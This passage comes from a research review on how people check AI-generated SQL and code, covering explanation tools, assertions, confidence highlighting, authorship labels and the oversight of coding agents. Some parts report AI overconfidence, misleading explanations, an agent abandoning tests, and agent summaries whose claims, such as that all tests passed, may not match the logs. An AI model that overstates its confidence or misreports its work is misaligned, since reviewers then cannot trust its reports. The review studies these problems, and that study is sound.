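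*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, which explains SQL queries by fixed rules. It splits a query into clauses and looks up a translation for each keyword, operator and function. For example, `WHERE` becomes "Keep the records where" and `SUM(quantity)` becomes "the sum value of quantity". STEPS then puts the sentences in the order in which the database carries out the clauses, because an SQL query begins with the result, which the database works out near the end.

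In SQL, the faulty November program would look like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(quantity)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2021-11-01' AND '2021-11-30'
  AND order_status = 'Returned to Seller'
```

A later system, SQLucid, uses the same kind of explanation and connects it to the data. As Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, describe, the user can click on any step to see the table at that point. SQLucid builds a temporary query from that step and all the earlier ones, fills any gap with a placeholder such as `SELECT *` (which returns every column), and runs it on the full database. For the November query, the seller would see roughly this:

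| Explanation | Temporary query | Result shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In table orders. | `SELECT * FROM orders` | All five orders |
| 2. Keep the records where order_date is between 2021-11-01 and 2021-11-30 and order_status is Returned to Seller. | `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE ...` | The two returned November orders |
| 3. Return the sum value of quantity. | The complete query | 5 |

SQLucid also has visual links, which open a table or highlight a column when the user points at its name in a sentence. Tian and colleagues added the links after three people tried the plain explanations in a pilot study. The participants had trouble with steps that joined tables, and found it tedious to look up every column the text mentioned.

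If a step is wrong, the user can rewrite its sentence, and SQLucid regenerates that part of the query. Tian and colleagues give the example of Alice, a social scientist who asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022. One step of the explanation reads "Keep the records where month is January." Anyone who remembers the question can see this is wrong. The query also ignores the year, which is harder to spot because Alice has to notice that a step is missing.

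An explanation's wording can still hide an error. STEPS can replace column names with more readable ones that someone has prepared for the database. If that person had renamed "quantity" to "number of items", the third step of the November explanation would be as ambiguous as the seller's question.

### When a model writes the explanation

Programmers choose names that convey what their code is for, and models rely on those names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in working code with names from unrelated programs. The code still did the same thing, but the models' answers often shifted towards what the new names suggested. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a summary that matched the misleading names and contradicted the code. Different prompts and further training did not eliminate the problem. All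 the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may be harder to mislead.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports how GPT-4o summarised code for the game Minesweeper. When the code had its original names, the model identified the game and described how a player wins, but when the names were meaningless, it only described the code line by line. A line-by-line description is tedious to read, but it is closer to what fixed rules would produce.

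Most names are accurate, so a model usually explains code better when it uses them. But in AI-generated code, the model that made the mistake also chose the names. A function intended to count products will probably be named for that, even if the code does something else. Comments can mislead in the same way, as did the one in the bigram program about resolving ties alphabetically.

Explanations of bugs can also sound convincing and be wrong. In an example from *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), a model explained a bug in a function that generates random text. According to the explanation, the bug was a condition that required two values to be zero when either one should have been enough. The real bug was that the function never checked whether its list of characters was missing or empty. When prompted to verify its explanation, the model confirmed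 it.

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports how often such mistakes occurred in earlier studies. In one, 67.2% of line-by-line explanations were correct. In another, 93% of explanations of faulty programs contained at least one correct statement, but half also contained an incorrect one, and a third left out at least one of the program's logical errors. Today's models are much more capable and probably make fewer such mistakes. But a reader who can't check an explanation against the code will find it hard to tell which of its statements are true.

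### Which errors a faithful explanation can reveal

Fixed rules work well for SQL queries, which have only a few kinds of clause. Python programs use thousands of library functions, too many to write a rule for each. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system that translates most conditions, loops and calculations by rule, and uses a model to write a short phrase describing each library call.

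To find out how many errors this text could reveal, Yuan and colleagues collected bugs that two recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, made on 148 difficult Python tasks. Two experienced programmers judged whether a reader who didn't know Python could recognise each bug from the text. They judged that a reader could recognise 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs and 169 of Claude's 203. For almost nine in ten of these recognisable bugs, the reader would need only the faulty line and a few lines around it.

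Close to half of the visible bugs arose because the prompt left something unspecified. A program might return a default value when the user expected an error message. A reader who knows what they want can object when they read this in the explanation. Most of the hidden bugs involved details of Python and its libraries. The explanation may correctly state which function the program calls and with what values, but only someone who knows the library will realise that it's the wrong function.

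These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary readers would find, because the two programmers knew each program was faulty and had the tests and error messages in front of them.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. Their system offered a better trade-off between checking time and code correctness than three other tools, including TiCoder. But it also highlighted suspicious lines and asked specific questions about them, so the plain-language text may not account for all of the advantage. The programs were all faulty, so the study can't show whether the system would lead people to reject good code. In the larger experiments, a language model with access to a correct program simulated the user.

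An explanation can also describe the code accurately and still hide a mismatch with the data. To see how well an expert could do with SQLucid, its first author used it for 100 database tasks. Five failed because of misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". The step "Keep the records where citizenship is French" sounds right to anyone who doesn't know which word the database uses. Even the first author, who had helped build the tool, missed the mismatch, although the table for that step was one click away.

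### Testing SQLucid

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with two earlier systems that help people correct AI-generated queries. MISP asks multiple-choice questions about the parts of a query that the model has low confidence in, then shows the SQL without explaining it. DIY lets the user correct names and values through drop-down menus, and shows intermediate results on a small sample of the database. The sample can confuse people because it may leave out relevant rows.

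The 30 participants all came from a university, and half had never used SQL. They had ten minutes with each tool to work through up to eight tasks. All three tools used the same model, whose first query was right about half the time.

| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Completed tasks that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.42 |

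Participants could skip a task they found too hard, so most of the wrong answers were probably false acceptances. If all of them were, people accepted a wrong query in 44% of completed tasks with MISP and in 15% with SQLucid. Accuracy and average confidence were both higher with SQLucid, but participants rated their confidence only once per tool, so the ratings can't show whether they felt less sure about the wrong queries.

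Knowing SQL made little difference to how many tasks people solved with SQLucid. Those who had never used the language solved an average of 5.4, and those who were fluent solved 5.9. Only five participants were fluent, but the result suggests that people can use these explanations without knowing SQL.

It is less clear that the explanations helped people find errors, because the tools also differed in how people could fix them. SQLucid users who noticed a missing step could type it in. DIY users could replace a column name from a menu but couldn't add a step, so they might have seen the problem and been unable to fix it. Participants skipped 19% of the tasks with MISP, 10% with DIY and 4% with SQLucid. The experiment shows that SQLucid as a whole worked better, but not how much of this came from better checking.

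The earlier STEPS study compared STEPS with the same two systems, MISP and DIY. Its 24 participants got 57% of their completed tasks right with MISP, 68% with DIY and 86% with STEPS. STEPS had editable explanations but lacked SQLucid's intermediate results and visual links. Comparing the two studies can't establish whether these extra features improved accuracy, because the studies used different sets of tasks. The studies also may not be independent, since their figures for MISP and DIY are almost identical and, in both, a participant 12 makes nearly the same remark about learning SQL.

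### Text with and without the data

A second SQLucid study tested the extra features directly. Eight people used four versions of the tool, all with editable explanations.

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| Text and visual links | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| Text and intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| Text with both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

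Tian and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are tiny. The eight participants completed about 39 tasks in total with text alone, and one more correct answer would have closed the gap between the worst and best versions. The study is too small to show whether intermediate results help people catch errors. The evidence that they save time is stronger, because people completed about 30% more tasks with both features than with text alone.

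The features clearly affected confidence, which was highest when participants had both. One participant said the answer in the text-only version might be correct, but they didn't trust it because they couldn't see how the sentences related to the data. That seems reasonable. But if accuracy was about the same in all four versions, the extra confidence didn't mean people were catching more errors.

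*QueryGenie* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model instead of fixed rules to write the steps. It first shows how it has matched the words of a request to columns in the database. Once the user has confirmed or corrected these matches, the model breaks the request into steps, each with an explanation and a piece of SQL that the user can run. If the explanation describes something that the SQL doesn't do, the user may see this in the result.

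Twelve people did six tasks with QueryGenie and six with Vanna, an existing conversational tool. Both tools used GPT-4o. Participants got 65 of 72 tasks right with QueryGenie and 48 of 72 with Vanna, but took 203 seconds per task instead of 130. Eight said QueryGenie made them feel more confident. Participants spent much of the extra time reading and understanding the steps, which most considered worthwhile. As with SQLucid, they could also correct the steps, and confirming the columns may have prevented some errors before there was any SQL to check.

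### Business users who saw only the explanation

In these database studies, participants had a precise description of what they were looking for and could see data as well as text. Virk and Liu's marketing and sales professionals had neither advantage. They saw only explanations, and the requests were broad, such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates. The analyses they judged used 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional TV company.

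A model wrote the explanations, but Virk and Liu checked each one against the code and corrected it where necessary, so participants had an accurate account of what the program did. Virk and Liu also warned participants about mistakes, offered a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8, and had them restate the method in their own words before they looked for flaws.

Even so, there were serious flaws that none of the ten participants in the first survey noticed, and many other flaws that only one person noticed. Lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain this. For example, most of these marketing professionals didn't object when the analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. Participants were better at noticing faulty logic than at noticing what the analysis had left out, which was also the harder of Alice's two problems. Some simply approved of the method in general terms. Others raised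 mistaken objections, such as that the AI should test its model on more data than it had used for training.

Virk and Liu suspected that people were missing the AI's decisions in long paragraphs. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, they divided the explanations into separate steps. For half of the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each decision, to remind people that the AI could have done something else.

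Separating the steps made a clear difference for only one flaw. In that case, the AI was asked how much sales would increase at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

| Explanation | People who noticed the pricing flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

With so few people, these differences could be due to chance. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the other two. If the drop from eight to four is real, the alternatives may have drawn people's attention away from a simple mistake. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical or focused too much on method. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

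The contrast with SQLucid suggests that a faithful explanation is most useful to someone who already knows what the right procedure looks like. A person who asked about the first quarter can reject "January" at once, but someone who wants to know what drives sales has nothing to compare the explanation with and would have to think of the holidays themselves.

### Explanations and trust in code review

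A person who reads a convincing explanation may become more willing to accept the result, whether or not it is right. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, measured both trust and acceptance. Their 34 participants, all with some experience of Python, decided whether to accept nine changes to an open-source project. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and participants saw one of three versions of its advice:

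- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with written feedback, averaging 320 words
- the recommendation and feedback, plus detailed explanations that appeared when the participant pointed at highlighted pieces of code

| Version | Trust, out of 5 | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 3.41 | 67% |
| With feedback | 3.77 | 89% |
| With feedback and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77% |

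Participants trusted the most detailed version significantly more than the recommendation alone. They agreed with the AI significantly more often with the feedback than with the recommendation alone. The other differences could be due to chance. The detailed explanations didn't significantly change how long people took to decide.

The study used only cases where the AI's recommendation matched what the project had done, so people who agreed with the AI also made the same decision as the project's maintainers. By that standard, the feedback helped people make better decisions. But the AI never gave bad advice, so the results can't show whether explanations help people resist it. The feedback might have persuaded them just as effectively if it had been wrong.

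Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations encourage people to question the AI. Only participants who had seen the detailed version expressed doubt about its reasoning in their written comments. One found the argument plausible but thought it contradicted the recommendation, and accepted a change the AI had said to reject. Such scrutiny could be valuable when the advice is bad, but here the advice was good, so if the detailed explanations did lead people to disagree more often, they made the decisions worse while raising trust.

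A programming error also made some changes appear more often with one version of the advice than with another, so some of the differences may come from the changes themselves. Explanations have had disappointing results in other settings too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, for example, explanations attached to assertions gave no overall benefit.

### Reading the explanation instead of the code

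People who can read code may stop doing so once they have an explanation. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to study six pieces of Java code of about 30 to 70 lines each. For three of the pieces, the students could ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, anything they liked. They then answered four questions about each piece without Gemini, but with the code still visible.

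Students answered an average of 3.22 questions correctly when they had used Gemini and 3.23 when they hadn't. Since they got full marks on about half of the pieces of code, the quiz was probably too easy to reveal much of a benefit. It also tested whether they understood working code, so it can't show whether Gemini would have helped them find mistakes.

To measure mental effort, White and colleagues had the students press a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. People respond more slowly when they are concentrating on something else. Reaction times were 11.2% longer in the tasks with Gemini, even though the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. The students' own ratings of effort and difficulty did not differ significantly.

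White and colleagues think the extra load came from having to manage the AI as well as understand the code. The effect continued during the quiz, when students could no longer use Gemini, with reaction times still 6.9% longer. Students may have understood the code less well and so had to work harder to answer the questions. But greater effort isn't always bad, and some students may just have been more engaged.

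Most students said they used the explanations as a guide, and some used them only to confirm what they had already worked out. Several checked Gemini's explanation against their own reading when the code was complicated, but believed it when the code looked simple. Roughly a quarter of the students relied largely on the explanation instead of the code. One wrote that they had "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". Another spent longer reading the explanation and felt they had missed vital information in the code.

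## Assertions, confidence marks and authorship labels

An explanation can take as long to read as the code it describes, but metadata attached to the code is much shorter. An assertion is often a single line, a confidence mark is a patch of colour, and an authorship label may be one word. If users could rely on these signals, they could accept most programs without reading them and focus on the doubtful parts.

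Assertions seem the most promising, because the computer can check them every time the program runs. But someone still has to decide whether each assertion is right, and Lahiri proposes that the user do this.

### Two mistakes in one line

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and colleagues discuss a function called `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. A model might propose this postcondition, where `ret` is the function's result:

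```python
assert any(abs(a - b) < threshold
           for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b) or not ret
```

The assertion passes if the result is False, or if two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold. That sounds like the description, but it goes wrong in two of these four cases:

| Numbers | Threshold | Function returns | Is the result right? | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
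| 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 | 0.5 | True | Yes | Passes |
| 1.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 0.5 | True | No | Fails |
| 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 | 0.5 | False | No | Passes |
| 2.0, 2.0, 5.0 | 0.5 | True | Yes | Fails |

In the third row, the function misses a close pair and the assertion doesn't catch it. The assertion is incomplete because it never checks a result of False, so a function that always returned False would pass every time.

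In the last row, the function is correct but the assertion is wrong. The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the program from comparing a number with itself. But it compares values rather than list positions, so it also skips the two separate 2.0s, whose difference is zero. A programmer who trusted the assertion might change a function that already worked.

### How well programmers judge assertions

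Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions about 26 short functions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants could assume that the function was correct, which made the task easier than checking real AI-generated code, where the mistake could be in the function or the assertion.

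Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Experience with programming, Python or assertions made no detectable difference to accuracy.

For `has_close_elements`, 76.9% recognised the correct assertion and 17.6% the incorrect one. But for a function about matching brackets, 82.4% recognised the incorrect assertion and 18.2% the correct one. A general readiness to accept what AI writes therefore can't explain all the mistakes.

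Suppose that 80% of a model's assertions are correct and a programmer judges 1,000 of them as accurately as these participants did. They will accept 591 of the 800 correct assertions and 102 of the 200 incorrect ones. The share of accepted assertions that are correct is

```text
591 / (591 + 102) ≈ 0.85
```

The experiment scored each judgement as right or wrong, and its description mentions no "unsure" option, so this calculation treats every missed error as an acceptance. On that basis, 85% of the assertions a programmer reads and accepts are correct, compared with 80% of unread assertions. The programmer also rejects 307 assertions, about two thirds of which are correct.

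Better models won't make this check more useful. If 95% of the assertions are correct and programmers judge them no better than they do now, 96.5% of the assertions they accept will be correct, and about nine in ten of their rejections will be mistakes.

Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they described the assertion exactly, and those that left out a requirement were harmful. For instance, one assertion required a list to be sorted and free of duplicates, but the comment mentioned only the sorting. Participants judged assertions less accurately with incomplete comments like this than with exact ones (p = .037). They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = .005).

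Participants were slightly better at judging how much an assertion covered. Their completeness ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could catch, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

### Why incorrect assertions look right

Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. Kaufman and colleagues found that these programmers often compared the assertion with the function or its description clause by clause. This works well when a clause is missing. For example, one function had to check that three numbers were all integers, and participants could see that the incorrect assertion didn't mention integers. Errors are harder to spot this way when every clause seems to have a counterpart. The condition `a != b` looks like a reasonable translation of "any two numbers", just as searching for "Adam" seemed a reasonable way to find people with that name.

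A list with two equal numbers would have exposed the mistake, but participants only occasionally tried to break an assertion that looked right. They judged an assertion incorrect in 29 cases and worked through an input that broke it in 18 of them. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the input to confirm it.

Intuition was unreliable. Participants relied on it at least partly in 12 of the 50 judgements and got seven of those wrong. Only 11 judgements were wrong in total, although Kaufman and colleagues had deliberately chosen some of the functions that gave people the most trouble.

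In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Even a short assertion can take time to judge properly. It might be better for software to search for an input on which the assertion and the program disagree, and let the user choose the right output.

### Marks on uncertain code

An assertion adds a line of code for the user to judge, whereas a confidence mark only draws attention to part of the existing program.

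The simplest confidence marks use token probabilities. A language model writes code as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. A tool can highlight the chosen tokens that had a low probability.

A low probability may only mean the model had several good options. In the November returns program, it could have called its result `answer`, `total`, `count` or `result`. If it gave all four names the same probability, `answer` would have at most 0.25 and might be highlighted, even though any of them would work. But a model that took "items" to mean units would probably give `sum` a high probability, so the real mistake would not be highlighted.

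In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues proposed marking the tokens that a programmer is most likely to edit. To estimate which tokens those were, they had nine programmers correct code written by Codex, with six working on each program, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed.

One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra 0 to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that 0. The method based on token probabilities instead highlighted correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`.

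Thirty programmers at a large technology company then corrected three programs, one without highlights and one with each kind. They had ten minutes per program.

| | No highlights | Token probability | Likelihood of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens edited or removed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
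| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

With edit-based highlights, people were significantly faster than with highlights based on token probability, and they added less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = .145). Highlights based on token probability gave no measurable benefit over no highlights.

These results show what good marks might achieve, but not that a tool could produce them for new code. The edit-based highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. Every program contained errors, so the experiment also can't show whether highlights lead people to change code that works.

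Participants rated even the better highlights roughly neutral for usefulness. One couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted text, add something to it or distrust the whole line. There was also a hint that people relied too much on the highlights. Deleting the highlighted 0 from the base 7 program made it pass the tests, but it still failed on one unusual input. About as many people missed this failure with edit-based highlights as without them, but those who missed it submitted their code sooner if they had the highlights. Only two or three people per group missed it, so the difference in time may be due to chance.

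### Does a model's confidence track correctness?

Later work has tried to produce marks without human editors. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) consider a score good if it is lower for lines that need changing. They took GPT-4o programs that failed their tests and had stronger models look for the smallest repair. They could then measure how often a method gave a line changed by the repair a lower score than an unchanged line. Random scores would be right half the time.

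Token probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 61% of the time. Having a model rate the lines of the finished program raised this to 75%. The best method, at 78%, was a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict errors from a model's internal activity as it processes the code.

However, these figures come from probes trained on problems similar to those in the test. On functions from real GitHub projects, probes trained only on other kinds of problem reached 66% at best, compared with 63% for token probabilities. Highlights based on either would miss many errors and mark a lot of good code.

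A score for the whole program has the same problem, and a low calibration error can hide it. Suppose a model gets half its programs right and gives each one a 50% chance of being correct. Its scores match its success rate, but they don't help anyone tell which programs are correct.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that, on Python tasks, rescaled token probabilities from a Qwen coding model differed from its success rate by only about two percentage points on average. But they scored a success higher than a failure only 55.5% of the time. A method that used the model's internal representations did so 71.1% of the time.

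Models can also express confidence in words or numbers, but they tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult changes to existing software. A second agent, based on the same model, then reviewed each change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Success ranked above failure |
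|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Newer models succeed more often, so the same confidence estimates would now be closer to the truth. But if a model's estimates are almost the same for its successes and failures, they still won't help a user find the failures.

Models may be more overconfident in large projects. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports how often models produced insecure code and rated it at least 80% likely to be secure. GPT-4o-mini did this in 16.9% of its answers to short, self-contained tasks and 83.2% of its repairs to real projects. The other two models tested showed similar increases. The project tasks involved known vulnerabilities, so they differed from the short tasks in more than size.

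One promising approach is to compare a model's confidence with its past record. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a model's earlier tasks, its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the system finds 50 similar ones on which the model was about as confident and calculates how often it was right. This can reveal, for example, that a model stating 90% confidence is right only 60% of the time on such tasks. The model then sees some of the 50 cases and revises its estimate, and the system averages the two figures.

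This makes the scores useful for deciding what to check. Setting aside the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points on agent tasks. But the system needs a record of how earlier tasks turned out. A company that tests all its code can collect one, whereas someone who asks for an occasional spreadsheet calculation may never find out which answers were wrong.

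### Telling people that an AI wrote the code

An authorship label is easy to produce and can be accurate, but good and bad AI-generated code get the same label. The label can help only by changing how people check the code.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants, most of them students, to find and fix bugs in the same three Java programs, which contained code by GitHub Copilot. The researchers told half of the participants where the code came from. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written it.

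An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and the code editor recorded what they did.

| | Told | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | .042 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | .042 |
| Time with eyes fixed on the text, in seconds | 254 | 207 | .050 |
| Uses of search and code-tracing features | 4.6 | 2.8 | .078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | .093 |

Participants who knew about the AI fixed more bugs and reported more effort. They also seem to have searched the code more, though the evidence for this is weaker. Tang and colleagues compared many kinds of behaviour between two groups of 14, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

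The label may have worked partly because it led people to expect certain kinds of mistakes. One of Copilot's programs described zoo animals and gave its lion feathers, an error participants thought a human wouldn't make. Some participants said AI-generated code was more likely to have faulty logic than faulty details, so they would concentrate on the logic. This helps only if their beliefs about AI mistakes are accurate, and Copilot's mistakes in 2024 are a poor guide to those of current models.

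All the code in the study needed repair, so extra suspicion could only help. With code that is mostly right, it would slow reviewers down and might lead them to reject correct code. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers were less likely to accept changes when they believed a machine had written them. A label also becomes less useful as AI writes more of the code, because it no longer singles out the parts that deserve extra attention.

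### Signals a user can act on

A signal can help only if it differs between right and wrong code. The user must also be able to check it or act on it, which is difficult with a bare number or a patch of colour.

Kaddour and colleagues describe a change to Open Library, an online book catalogue, that was supposed to make searches return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewing agent saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being right. Another agent, told to look for bugs, gave it 25% because a different part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results. The change did fail. The lower estimate might make a user suspicious, but the reason for it is more useful because the user can run a search and see whether the identifier appears.

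Asking for bugs doesn't always make the estimates more informative. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad changes by almost the same amount. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for bad changes than for good ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, build a score from claims that a user can inspect. In their example, a coding agent must fix a function that leaves out the last number when it calculates an average. Their system divides "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced", and searches the record of the agent's work for evidence about each. The agent ran the repaired function and got the right average, which supports the first claim. But it gave up on running the project's tests when some software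 failed to install.

A model estimates the probability of each claim, and the system multiplies the estimates. If the bug is 95% likely to be fixed and the change is 60% likely to have broken nothing else, the overall score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. This is an approximation because it treats the claims as independent. On three sets of agent tasks, with agents based on GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, these scores were better calibrated than those from simpler methods.

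A user who sees a score of 57% can find the weak claim and run the missing tests. King and colleagues compared the scores with the agents' actual success, but that comparison doesn't show whether people make better decisions when they can see the claims. The claims also have to match what the user wanted. For the November returns program, the system might list the claim "the program counts the returned items", find good evidence for it because customers did return five units, and give the wrong answer a high score.

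## Checking the work of coding agents

A programmer who asks for a single function can check it by reading it or running it on an input. A coding agent given a larger job returns changes to many files, along with an account of how it made and tested them.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed logs from 45 real sessions with coding agents. The agents used tools, for example to edit a file or run a command, 20,577 times, or about 460 times per session. About 42% of the sessions spanned more than a day. The code can also be longer than necessary. On a standard set of real software bugs, Wang and colleagues found that agents' fixes were consistently longer than the reference fixes.

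### What an agent hands over

Suppose the seller from the November returns example asks an agent to add a page to the shop's website showing how many items customers returned each month. The agent might provide all of these:

| Artifact | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | Whether the code follows the plan |
| Diff, a list of added and removed lines | Exactly what changed in the files | Whether the change does what the seller wants |
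| Test results | The code gave the expected outputs on the inputs tried | Whether those expectations are right, and what happens on other inputs |
| Log | Which commands ran, and what they returned | Whether they were the right commands |
| Screenshot | What the page looked like at one moment | Whether the number is right, and what happens after a click |
| Summary | What the agent claims to have done | Whether the claims are true |

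A summary of an agent's work can differ from the log because the model writes the summary, while the software around the model records the log as the agent works. Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, note that tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already capture the agent's commands, the information it looked up, its changes to files and its test results. If the model writes in its summary that all the tests passed, a reviewer can check the log to see whether they ran.

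Screenshots are quick to check, but they show only what a program displays. A screenshot of the web shop that Vir and colleagues describe would have shown the message "Discount applied!" even though the customer never got the discount.

### How experienced developers work with agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers chose, and interviewed them afterwards. They also surveyed another 99 developers.

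The developers observed in the study mostly kept the work small enough to check. All eleven who were creating new features either wrote the plan themselves or revised one with the agent. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical participant asked for about two steps per prompt.

How the developers checked the agent's work depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine of the 13 were working within their expertise. They reviewed every change by reading the diff, and usually also ran the program or its tests. Three were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions, refused some of the software it proposed installing, and judged the program by how it behaved. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar project.

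Five participants tested more systematically with agents than without them. One had the agent write tests for every change. Others still had to test by hand when the work involved a user interface or a database.

Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. None thought agents were suitable for working completely on their own.

Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many errors anyone caught. Participants knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The survey went to people active in AI-related software projects, and only 6% replied. Agents can now work for hours on large tasks, so asking for only two steps at a time slows a developer down much more than it did in 2025.

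### Approving actions without inspecting them

Usage data from 2026 are less reassuring. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts, and in manual mode it also asks permission for individual actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

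Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

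Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But low stakes alone don't explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

The experiment measured whether people notice dangerous actions, not whether they notice wrong code. Someone could read every request carefully and still accept a page that counts units instead of products. Plans are better suited to catching that kind of mistake because they are short and describe what the agent is about to build. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although some users may have rejected them because they changed their minds.

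Experience doesn't seem to make people supervise every action more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study and reports that new users automatically approve all actions in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

In a team, code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower.

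Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the others. The code may have improved, or people may have been reading it less closely. In an open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review.

Reviewers also increasingly use AI to help them read code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

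### What reviewers want before they approve

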